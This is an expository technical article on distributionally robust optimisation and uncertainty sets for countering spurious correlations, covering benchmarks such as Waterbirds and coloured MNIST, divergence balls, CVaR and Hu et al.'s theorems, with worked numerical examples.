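# Uncertainty sets in distributionally robust learning against spurious correlations

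## Background: spurious correlations and training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model against the worst of several possible test conditions. The developer first chooses a set of probability distributions, called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set. Training then minimises the model's expected loss under whichever distribution in the set makes that loss highest. One use of DRO is to counter spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but may not hold in use. How well DRO works for this purpose depends mostly on which distributions the developer includes in the set.

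### Ordinary training

A classifier takes an input x, say a photo, and returns a label y, say "landbird". Its training examples come from a probability distribution p over pairs of inputs and labels, the training distribution. The examples it meets later come from a test distribution q. Most machine learning rests on the assumption that q and p are the same. Under that assumption there is an obvious thing to do, which is to choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). For a model with parameters θ and N training examples, it solves

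$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction on one example is.

In classification, people usually care about the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so its average is the error rate. This loss is awkward to train on because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so an algorithm that improves a model in small steps can't use it to determine which direction to step. Developers therefore train on a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Lower cross-entropy usually goes with fewer mistakes, but cross-entropy can also fall while the number of mistakes stays the same, for example when a model gives a photo's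 correct label a higher probability but still misclassifies the photo.

The assumption that q equals p often fails because people collect training data in some places and times and use the model in others. This mismatch is called distribution shift. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, treats it as an alignment problem too, since a system that behaves as intended on its training distribution may stop doing so after deployment.

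### Spurious correlations

The standard test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). They labeled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of landbirds have a land background. A classifier could therefore label most training images correctly from the background alone.

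To measure whether it does, researchers divide the data into groups, usually one for each combination of a label with a spurious attribute. Waterbirds has four: landbirds on land, landbirds on water, waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a common image network on Waterbirds by ERM, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on its worst group. The average weights each group by its share of the training data, so the rare groups barely affect it. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness appeared only on new images.

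The same researchers also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which the correlation occurs naturally. The label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training faces, 1,387 are blond men. ERM gave 94.8% average accuracy but 41.1% on the worst group, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harsher test, coloured MNIST, made from a well-known set of handwritten digits. The label records whether the digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the researchers flipped it at random a quarter of the time, so even a classifier that identified every digit correctly would match the label on only 75% of images. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour matched the label on 80% of images in one part of the training data and 90% in the other,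 but on only 10% of the test images. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test. A network given the same images in grey scored 73.0% in the test.

These datasets illustrate two reasons why ERM learns to use a spurious feature. In coloured MNIST, colour is the better predictor on the training distribution, so a learner that minimises average loss there should use it. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label, so a model that recognised birds perfectly would beat one that used the background, but backgrounds are easier to learn. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that the average loss takes no account of the spurious attribute, so a model trained by ERM will prioritise that attribute when it correlates strongly with the label and is relatively easy to learn.

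The same thing happens outside benchmarks. A network trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three American hospitals turned out to use a metal token that technicians put on the patient, in a slightly different position at each hospital. Ordinary testing can easily miss such a fault because, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, validation and test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, so average accuracy stays high until the model reaches a new environment.

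Results on these benchmarks should be read with caution. Sagawa and colleagues note that they balanced the backgrounds in the Waterbirds validation set, which makes it easier to tune a method than it would be with data as skewed as the training set. Results also transfer poorly from one dataset to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared published scores for 22 methods and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. This is probably partly because NICO++ is hard for other reasons. By their measure, spurious correlation contributes little to its difficulty but a lot to that of Waterbirds and CelebA. Even so, the rankings of methods on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly similar.

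### What makes a correlation spurious

In statistics a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers seldom use the word that way. Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers on the subject for *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* and found only 12 that relied on a causal definition. The most common idea, found in 126 papers, was that a model should use correlations that generalise to unseen data. Arjovsky and colleagues use a version of this idea, calling a correlation spurious if one would not expect it to hold in future data as it did in past data.

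The two definitions differ. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, but the link is stable, so someone predicting tides could reasonably use it.

Defining spuriousness by generalisation requires specifying the distributions to which a correlation should generalise. Bell and Wang note that no model can generalise to every possible distribution. Every correlation fails in some distribution, so requiring generalisation to all of them would make every correlation spurious. Yet papers rarely state which distributions they mean. "Natural" shifts could mean photos from another city or from another continent, and a correlation might hold in one but not the other.

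### The worst-case objective

DRO makes the developer answer that question, because the objective cannot be written down without a set of test distributions, Q:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{q\in Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

The inner supremum is the model's adversarial risk, which is the largest expected loss that any distribution in Q produces for the model θ, or the least upper bound if no single distribution attains it. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016; final version 2018) describes the objective as a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary sees the learner's model and picks the distribution in Q that gives it the highest expected loss. The learner, knowing this, chooses the model for which that loss is lowest. The adversary may pick different distributions for different models,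 since each model has its own weaknesses.

If a model's adversarial risk is 0.1, its expected loss is at most 0.1 under every q in Q, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which q will occur. In practice, the developer estimates the risk from a finite sample, so the bound holds only up to sampling error. There is no bound for distributions outside Q. Choosing Q therefore means assuming which distributions the model may face, just as using ERM means assuming that q equals p. If Q contains only p, the DRO objective reduces to minimising the ordinary expected loss. Adding distributions to Q extends the guarantee to more cases, but it can raise a model's adversarial risk and never lowers it.

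The guarantee also applies to the loss in the formula, and a bound on cross-entropy is not a bound of the same size on the error rate. Hu and colleagues proved that, with one widely used kind of uncertainty set, training for the worst case tends to produce the classifier that is best for the training distribution.

### From operations research to machine learning

The worst-case objective is much older than its use on neural networks. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it through operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programming, which chooses the decision with the best expected result under a known probability distribution. ERM descends from this idea. Stochastic programming assumes the distribution is known, but a decision tuned to one distribution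 can turn out badly if that distribution is slightly wrong.

In 1958 Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must decide how much stock to order, knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf looked for the order that does best under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance, and researchers commonly credit this study as the start of DRO. In 1973 Soyster proposed robust optimisation, a more drastic approach that drops probabilities and guards against the worst single value in a set. It was long neglected until researchers revived it in the late 1990s. Robust optimisation can be very conservative because it treats rare values the same as common ones. DRO sits between stochastic programming and robust optimisation, because it keeps probabilities but guards against the worst distribution in a set.

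Early uncertainty sets, following Scarf, contained every distribution with given values for a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these values, so the sets always contained implausible members. By 2013, Ben-Tal and colleagues had introduced sets that contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution, usually the empirical distribution of the observed data. Machine learning researchers adopted this construction and later added others, such as the sets of group mixtures in Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues.

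Much of the older work used uncertainty sets for a somewhat different purpose. It assumed that the true distribution stays fixed and that the planner has too little data to know it, so the set can shrink towards a single distribution as data accumulate. With a spurious correlation, the test distribution q differs from the training distribution p, and more training data of the same kind do not help. A million more pictures with 95% of waterbirds on water would give a very precise estimate of p but no information about q. Hu and colleagues make this distinction explicitly and keep the size of the set fixed as the data grow, whereas several earlier papers shrink it.

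### A four-group example

The effect of Q is easy to compute in a small example with invented numbers. The example imitates Waterbirds, except that the two kinds of bird are equally common. Suppose there are 10,000 training photos and two classifiers to choose from. The "background" classifier predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water and "landbird" otherwise. The "shape" classifier uses the bird's shape and misclassifies 10% of every group. Suppose also that each classifier has the same error rate on new photos from a group as on that group's training photos.

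| Group | Photos | Errors of the background classifier | Errors of the shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 4,750 | 0 | 475 |
| Landbird on water | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Waterbird on land | 250 | 250 | 25 |
| Waterbird on water | 4,750 | 0 | 475 |
| All photos | 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 1,000 (10%) |

ERM with the 0-1 loss chooses the background classifier because its error rate is 5%, while the shape classifier's is 10%. But the background classifier is wrong on every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%, compared with 90% for the shape classifier. Worst-group accuracy is itself a worst case over distributions. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) observe in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* that it amounts to performance under the mixture that puts all the probability on the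 worst group.

Suppose the proportions of the groups change while the photos within each group stay the same. The background classifier's error is then m, the share of mismatched photos (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land together), while the shape classifier's error stays at 10%. The background classifier is better when m is below 10%, and ERM selects it because m is 5% in training. If Q contains all mixtures with m up to 8%, the worst-case errors are 8% for background and 10% for shape, so DRO also selects the background classifier. If Q contains all mixtures with m up to 50%, the worst-case errors are 50% and 10%, so DRO selects the shape classifier.

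A set is unrepresentative if it leaves out test distributions the model will be used on. For example, the set that allows at most 8% mismatched photos is unrepresentative when half the photos in use are mismatched. A set is over-pessimistic if it is so wide that minimising the worst-case error over it gives no useful guidance. For example, if the adversary may put all the probability on whichever photos a classifier gets wrong, a classifier that uses background and one that uses shape both have a worst-case error of 100%.

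## Sets that reweight the training examples

In the four-group example, the adversary could change the proportions of the groups but not the photos within each group. A well-studied family of uncertainty sets applies the same idea to individual examples. The adversary may make any training example more or less common, so the data need not be divided into groups. A limit on the total change determines the set's size.

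### Weights and divergence balls

The density ratio r(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y) is how many times more likely an example is under the test distribution q than under the training distribution p. Suppose q gives no probability to anything that is impossible under p. Mathematicians call this condition absolute continuity. The expected loss under q then equals a weighted average under p,

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[r\,\ell],$$

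so choosing a test distribution amounts to choosing a weight for every example.

An f-divergence measures how far these weights stray from 1:

$$D_f(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{p}[f(r)],$$

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The divergence is zero when q equals p, and it is never negative, because f is convex and the weights average 1. An f-divergence ball contains every q whose divergence from p is at most the radius δ. For N training examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, Hu and colleagues write the worst case as

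$$\max_{r_1,\dots,r_N}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad r_i\ge 0,\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = 1,\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(r_i)\le\delta .$$

The first two conditions make the weights a probability distribution, and the third keeps that distribution inside the ball. The losses depend on the model, so the worst-case weights change during training.

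Two especially common choices of f are f(r) = r log r, which gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and f(r) = (r − 1)², which gives the Pearson (or chi-square) divergence. Some authors halve the Pearson formula, so radii from different papers may need converting before they can be compared.

The worst-case weights follow from ordinary constrained optimisation. Each positive weight satisfies f′(r_i) = (ℓ_i − η)/λ, where λ acts as a price on divergence and η adjusts the weights so that they average 1. For the Kullback-Leibler ball this gives

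$$r_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{\ell_j/\lambda}},$$

so every example keeps some weight, and each fixed increase in loss multiplies the weight by the same factor. For the Pearson ball it gives

$$r_i = \frac{(\ell_i - c)_+}{2\lambda},$$

where c is a cutoff and (·)₊ replaces negative numbers with zero. Examples with losses below the cutoff get no weight, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. In both cases a larger radius means a smaller λ and a steeper rise.

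If the Pearson radius is small enough that no weight reaches zero, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus √δ times the standard deviation of the losses. Minimising it therefore penalises uneven losses. Kuhn and colleagues also note this connection to variance penalties.

### Subpopulations and conditional value at risk

It is hard to say what a divergence of, say, 0.8 means for a collection of photos. Another set has a parameter that is easier to interpret. It contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the data, which means every q for which

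$$p = a\,q + (1-a)\,q' \quad\text{for some } a\ge\alpha \text{ and some distribution } q'.$$

This is the same as requiring that no weight exceed 1/α. If an example were more than 1/α times as common under q as under p, the fraction α of the data drawn from q would already contain more of that example than p does.

To do the most harm, the adversary gives the maximum weight 1/α to the examples with the highest losses and zero to the rest, with an intermediate weight at the boundary if needed. The result is the average loss over the worst α of the examples. It is known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). As Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set out, it also equals

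$$\min_{\eta}\ \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\ell_i-\eta)_+\Big\}.$$

With this form, a learner can minimise over η and the model's parameters together, without solving for the weights. Levy and colleagues instead drew a small random batch of examples at each step and found the worst-case weights within the batch. On average this underestimates the true worst case, but in their experiments the error was negligible even with batches of 10. Their methods needed 9 to 36 times fewer gradient computations than using the whole dataset at every step.

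To see how the sets differ, suppose five examples have losses of 0, 2, 2, 4 and 6, so the ordinary average is 2.8.

| Loss | ERM | Subpopulations, α = 0.4 | Pearson, δ = 0.8 | Kullback-Leibler, δ ≈ 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.35 |
| Weighted average loss | 2.8 | 5 | 4.6 | 4.24 |

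With α = 0.4, no weight may exceed 2.5, so the adversary gives a weight of 2.5 to each of the two highest losses, 4 and 6. The result is their average, 5. At η = 3, the formula with η also gives 3 + (1 + 3)/2 = 5.

In the Pearson column, the cutoff is 1 and each weight is half the loss above that cutoff. The weights add up to 5, as required. Their squared distances from 1 are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, and the average of these, 0.8, equals the radius. The Kullback-Leibler weights are in the proportions 1 : 2 : 2 : 4 : 8, doubling with every 2 units of loss.

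The subpopulation weights have a Pearson divergence of 1.5, so they lie outside the Pearson ball in the table. A ball of radius 1.5 would contain them, but also weights that give a slightly higher loss, up to about 5.16. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the general result that if every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, the worst group's loss is at most the CVaR at level α, which is at most the worst case over a large enough Pearson ball.

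### Protecting groups without knowing them

That ordering made these sets attractive to people who had no group labels. A developer who knows that no group is smaller than α can bound the loss of every group without knowing which examples belong to which group or how many groups there are.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, applied the idea to services such as speech recognition, whose operators often don't ask users about their accent or background. A model trained by ERM may work poorly for speakers with a minority accent. If some of them stop using the service, the next version of the model will have less data from that group and may work even worse for those who remain.

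One method trains against a Pearson ball of radius (1/α − 1)², where α is a lower bound on the size of the smallest group. This radius is generous, since 1/α − 1 suffices when α is at most one half. For a fixed cutoff, the method minimises the average squared amount by which losses exceed the cutoff.

The first simulation started with two groups of users that were equally large and equally well served. In each round, a classifier was fitted to the current users, and some users left in proportion to their group's error rate. With ERM, small random differences between the groups grew, and in most runs the accuracy for one group fell sharply after about 300 rounds. With DRO, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

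The second test used an autocomplete system for tweets in two dialects, African-American English and Standard-American English. The researchers trained ten simple language models, five by ERM and five by DRO, on mixtures containing 10% to 90% African-American English. They had 1,000 crowd workers retype tweets using one of the models, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and say whether they would keep using it. They fed the answers into the model of user departures and estimated that DRO raised median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight losses for the majority.

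This is encouraging but fairly indirect evidence. The researchers simulated the departures and assigned each worker a dialect instead of recruiting its speakers. The bound can also be loose. Hashimoto and colleagues note that it works best when losses differ much more between groups than within them. If a group that is well served on average has a few examples with very high losses, DRO may upweight those examples instead of the group that is worse off.

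In the Waterbirds dataset, the smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up about 1.2% of the training images. A subpopulation set that includes this group must allow image weights of up to about 86 times their uniform value, so it also includes every other collection of the same size. The set's definition does not favour images that share a background over images that are blurred or mislabelled.

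Wrong labels mattered in practice. Zhai and colleagues trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, using ERM and two DRO methods, CVaR and a Pearson ball. Both DRO methods had lower average and worst-group accuracy than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. After the researchers removed the 1,000 training examples (out of 5,049) that ERM models fitted worst, DRO became accurate and stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels made ERM only slightly worse but DRO much worse again.

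Their remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction of the highest losses at each step before finding the worst case among the rest. It improved on DRO in their experiments. But a rare group can have the highest losses too, and discarding 2% of the examples could remove every waterbird on land. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO's algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data. Hashimoto and colleagues had left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist outliers, and I don't think DORO settles the question.

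### Shifting only the inputs

If the adversary can reweight only the inputs, it can't select wrong labels. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) studies a set that contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the inputs x. The distribution of the label y given x stays as it was in training, an assumption known as covariate shift. If a tenth of the labels for some kind of input are wrong, the adversary can make that kind of input more common, but a tenth of its labels will still be wrong.

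The worst case is now the CVaR of the conditional risk E[ℓ | x], the loss at input x averaged over the labels x might have. This worst case is never larger than the one over subpopulations of whole examples (x, y).

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference between reweighting whole examples and reweighting only inputs by fitting a line through the origin. In their data, 85% of the points lie to the right of zero and have very noisy labels. The other 15% lie to the left, have no noise and follow a line with the opposite slope. ERM fits the right-hand points and does badly on the left. An adversary that may reweight whole examples mostly picks right-hand points with large noise, so it overstates the risk and overlooks the minority. It picks the left-hand points if it may reweight only inputs.

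The assumption also rules out any change in the probability of a label given the input. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) gives the example of a model that learns to predict heart disease from obesity in the general population. Smokers are often underweight and still have a high risk of heart disease, so the model may fail at a clinic that treats many of them. If the data don't record smoking, the probability of disease given weight differs between the general population and the clinic, so a covariate-shift set doesn't include the clinic's distribution.

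This is a serious restriction for spurious correlations. In coloured MNIST, a standard benchmark, the probability of a label given a digit and its colour changes between training and test, so no covariate-shift set contains the test distribution. A set of subpopulations of whole examples can contain it. If the two parts of the training data are equally large, colour disagrees with the label on 15% of training images and 90% of test images, so weights of up to 6 are enough. In Waterbirds, another standard benchmark, the whole image determines the label, so the change in backgrounds is a covariate shift. But Duchi and colleagues show that when the input determines the label, the worst case over covariate shifts is the same as the worst case over subpopulations of whole examples, so assuming covariate shift doesn't by itself narrow the set.

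Srivastava and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the distribution of the label is held fixed given both the input and the missing variable, and human annotators are asked what that variable might be. Duchi and colleagues let the missing variable change the conditional risk by a bounded amount. As the bound grows, their uncertainty set expands from the covariate-shift set towards the set of all subpopulations.

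The narrower set is also harder to use, because the conditional risk is an average over labels and most datasets have only one label for each input. Replacing that average with the one observed loss again lets the adversary select on noise. If several people can label each input, averaging over their labels solves the problem, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√n + 1/√m for n inputs and m labels per input. This isn't possible when an input describes a unique person with a single outcome.

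Otherwise the developer has to assume that similar inputs have similar conditional risks. The method of Duchi and colleagues then spreads losses between neighbouring examples, so a region of high losses keeps its weight but an isolated high loss counts for little. The guarantee is weak when inputs have many dimensions. In its most favourable case, the error bound shrinks as n^(−1/(d+1)) for n examples in d dimensions, so halving it with d = 10 takes 2,048 times as much data. The method did much better than this in their simulations, beating both ERM and DRO over whole examples with 50 dimensions and more than about 1,000 examples. Images are harder because the method needs a distance that places similar pictures close together, and a distance between raw pixels is unlikely to do so.

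### Examples that no weight can produce

These sets can only make existing kinds of example more or less common. Suppose the 500 mismatched photos were missing from the four-group example, so that every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. The background classifier would make no mistakes on the training photos, so its error would be 0 under any weights. The shape classifier's worst-case error would be at least 10%. DRO would therefore choose the background classifier at every radius, even if half the photos seen in deployment were mismatched.

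The same thing can happen when p gives mismatched photos some probability but the training sample contains none, because in practice the weights apply to the sample.

Absolute continuity imposes this limit. The Kullback-Leibler and Pearson divergences enforce it because both become infinite when q gives probability to something that p excludes. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, stays finite in that case. Kuhn and colleagues therefore distinguish a restricted total variation ball, which only reweights, from an unrestricted one, which may include new examples. The unrestricted ball doesn't require new examples to be plausible, so its adversary can move a share of the probability equal to the radius onto whatever possible input and label give the model its highest loss.

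## Hu et al. (2018): why a divergence ball leads back to the training distribution

A divergence ball can fail even when it contains the test distribution. Hu et al. proved that if the aim is to make few classification errors, minimising the worst-case loss over an f-divergence ball leads to the classifier that is best for the training distribution, which is also the target of ERM. Theorem 1 covers the 0-1 loss, Theorems 2 and 3 cover the surrogate losses used in training, and Theorem 4 concerns a narrower uncertainty set that Hu et al. propose instead.

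### Under the 0-1 loss, only the error rate matters

Write R(θ) for the ordinary risk of a classifier θ and R_adv(θ) for its adversarial risk over an f-divergence ball. Under the 0-1 loss, R(θ) is simply the error rate on the training distribution. Theorem 1 compares any two classifiers. If R_adv(θ₁) is below 1, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)\iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2).$$

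Adversarial risk increases with the error rate until it reaches 1. If R_adv(θ₁) equals 1, every classifier with the same or a higher error rate also has an adversarial risk of 1, so adversarial risk can't distinguish between them. The same relationship holds when averages over a training sample replace the expectations.

In the proof, every mistake has a loss of 1, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one mistake to another. For any weights the ball allows, if we replace the weights on the mistakes by their average, and do the same for the correct answers, the total weight on mistakes stays the same, so the expected loss does too. The divergence cannot rise, because f is convex. The adversary can therefore maximize the expected loss with one weight for all mistakes and a lower one for all correct answers.

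Now suppose the classifier's error rate is p and the adversary raises the share of mistakes to q. Each mistake gets the weight a = q/p and each correct answer the weight b = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so the divergence is

$$p\,f(a) + (1-p)\,f(b).$$

The divergence needed to reach a given q depends on how many examples the classifier gets wrong, but not on which ones. The adversary picks the largest q that keeps the divergence within the radius δ. If a second classifier makes more mistakes before reweighting, the adversary needs less reweighting to reach the same q, and can raise q further before the divergence reaches δ. A higher error rate therefore gives a higher adversarial risk.

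Operations researchers had already found the same fact while studying how to plan under a limit on the probability of some bad event. Papers from 2013 and 2016 showed that the event's worst-case probability over a divergence ball depends only on its original probability, as Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) point out in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. The result applies to classifiers because a classification mistake is one such event.

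For the Pearson divergence, the formula above simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)), which gives

$$R_{\text{adv}} = p + \sqrt{\delta\,p(1-p)}$$

until the risk reaches 1, at p = 1/(1 + δ). With a radius of 0.5, the two classifiers from the four-group example compare as follows.

| | Background classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate in training | 5% | 10% |
| Worst-case weight on each mistake | 4.08 | 3.12 |
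| Worst-case weight on each correct answer | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Adversarial risk | 20.4% | 31.2% |

DRO chooses the background classifier, as ERM did. A Kullback-Leibler ball with the same radius is wider and gives about 38% and 50%, in the same order.

The adversary shifts the data differently for each classifier. The background classifier's mistakes are the 500 mismatched photos, so the adversary raises their share from 5% to 20.4%, which is the kind of shift the developer is worried about. The shape classifier's 1,000 mistakes are spread over all four groups, so the adversary makes birds with misleading shapes more common, whatever their background. The developer may have no reason to expect that shift, but the ball allows it, and it causes more errors than the first shift does.

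Enlarging the ball never gives the shape classifier the lower adversarial risk. The Pearson ball includes a test distribution in which half the photos are mismatched once its radius reaches about 4.26. At that radius, the adversarial risk is 50% for the background classifier and about 72% for the shape classifier, although the shape classifier would make only 10% errors on that test distribution. The shape classifier's adversarial risk reaches 100% at a radius of 9 and the background classifier's at 19, and from then on the two are tied.

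The result also holds for the sets of subpopulations that lead to CVaR. In *Boosted CVaR Classification*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) showed that the worst-case error over subpopulations of size α is the error rate divided by α, capped at 1. With α = 0.2, this gives 25% for the background classifier and 50% for the shape classifier. Srivastava and colleagues call the worst-case group in this situation degenerate because it consists of the misclassified examples and enough correctly classified ones to reach size α.

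Theorem 1 matters in practice mainly for evaluation. Developers often train a model with several different settings and keep the version that does best on held-out data. Hu and colleagues note that the version with the lowest adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is also the one with the lowest ordinary error rate. If a network classifies every training image correctly, as the one trained on Waterbirds did, this adversarial risk is zero on the training sample at every radius.

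Robustness still requires more data. When the error rate is near zero, a small rise in it causes a much larger rise in adversarial risk. With a Pearson radius of 0.5, a worst-case error of 1% requires an ordinary error of about 0.02%. Aigner-Horev and colleagues worked out how many examples this takes when some classifier available to the learner makes no mistakes. The number needed to bring the ordinary error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε, while the number needed to bring the worst case over a Pearson ball of fixed radius below ε grows as 1/ε². ERM remains a nearly optimal way to use those examples.

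### Classifiers that choose at random

Theorem 1 assumes that a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. A randomised classifier can have an expected loss between 0 and 1 on an example, so the theorem's reduction to a single error rate no longer holds. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five classifiers that are each 90% accurate, where at most one is wrong on any example. Each classifier alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1, because its mistakes make up the entire worst tenth of examples. Picking one of the five at random for each prediction lowers the CVaR to 0.2 and leaves the average accuracy at 90%.

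They built such mixtures by boosting, which trains models in sequence, each giving more weight to the examples earlier ones got wrong. On four datasets, including CelebA, the mixtures had lower CVaR than a single ERM model when α was small. The researchers warn that people could exploit a randomised classifier by resubmitting a request, such as a credit card application, until it succeeds.

The gain can be slight for spurious correlations. In the four-group example, a developer could use the shape classifier for a random quarter of predictions and the background classifier for the rest. At a Pearson radius of 0.5, this mixture would have an adversarial risk of 19.0%, lower than either classifier alone, but it would still misclassify 77.5% of mismatched photos.

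### Surrogate losses with an unrestricted model

Developers train on surrogates, so Theorem 1 doesn't settle what training over a divergence ball produces. Theorem 2 answers this for an idealised learner that knows the training distribution exactly and may use any (measurable) function as its model. It makes three further assumptions:

- The function f is differentiable.
- The surrogate is classification-calibrated, which means that minimising its expected value leads to the most probable label at each input.
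- The surrogate treats the classes symmetrically.

Cross-entropy qualifies, as do the logistic, hinge and exponential losses for two classes.

The Bayes-optimal classifier for p predicts the most probable label at every input, so it has the lowest possible error rate on the training distribution. Any solution of the worst-case problem agrees with this classifier on almost all inputs that have positive weight in the worst case. The objective does not constrain predictions at inputs with zero weight, but at least one solution agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier there too. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and a bounded loss, every weight is positive, so every solution agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier almost everywhere.

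The proof is by contradiction. Suppose 70% of the photos with a certain appearance show waterbirds, but the robust classifier predicts "landbird" for them. With a calibrated loss, it does so only if the adversary has given each landbird photo more than 7/3 times the weight of each waterbird photo, so that the landbirds outweigh the waterbirds in total. But a classifier that predicts "landbird" has a higher loss on the waterbirds, so the adversary could raise the expected loss by moving some weight back to them. This would also bring the per-photo weights closer together, so it would not increase the divergence. The original weights were therefore not the worst case.

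This matters for data such as coloured MNIST, where the colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does. The Bayes-optimal classifier for the training data therefore always predicts the label that the colour indicates, and it would be right on only 10% of the test images. By Theorem 2, an unrestricted learner using a divergence ball learns the same classifier.

In Waterbirds, the Bayes-optimal classifier recognises every bird correctly against any background, so returning to it would be a good result. Srivastava and colleagues point out more generally that, under covariate shift, a classifier that is Bayes-optimal for the training distribution is also optimal for the test distribution. ERM fails on Waterbirds because real networks learn from limited data, a case Theorem 2 doesn't cover.

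### Steeper losses

Theorem 3 applies to finite datasets and ordinary models, including linear models and neural networks. It requires a differentiable loss and a model that outputs a single number ŷ, which covers binary classification and ordinary regression. In binary classification, the sign of ŷ gives the predicted label. The margin m is ŷ times the correct label (+1 or −1). It is positive when the prediction is correct and further from zero when the model is more confident.

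The theorem uses the idea of a steeper loss. One loss is steeper than another, ℓ, if

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat y} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}$$

for some function h that is never negative, never decreases and is not constant. The slope of the loss determines how strongly an example affects training, so a steeper loss gives relatively more influence to examples that already have high losses. For instance, the exponential loss e^(−m) is steeper than the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), with h(ℓ) = e^ℓ. At a margin of −3, which is a confident mistake, the logistic loss is 3.0 and the exponential loss is 20.1.

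Every stationary point of DRO over an f-divergence ball is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss (Theorem 3). A stationary point is a setting of the parameters where the objective's gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. If the loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, as in logistic regression, such a point is a global minimum of both objectives.

At the solution, the worst-case weights never fall as the loss rises, because otherwise swapping two of them would increase the weighted loss. Examples with equal losses can be given equal weights, so the weight is a non-decreasing function of the loss. Using that function as h produces the steeper loss. With a Kullback-Leibler ball, h(ℓ) is proportional to e^(ℓ/λ), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier on the divergence constraint. If the radius makes λ = 1, DRO on the logistic loss has the same stationary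 point as ERM on the exponential loss.

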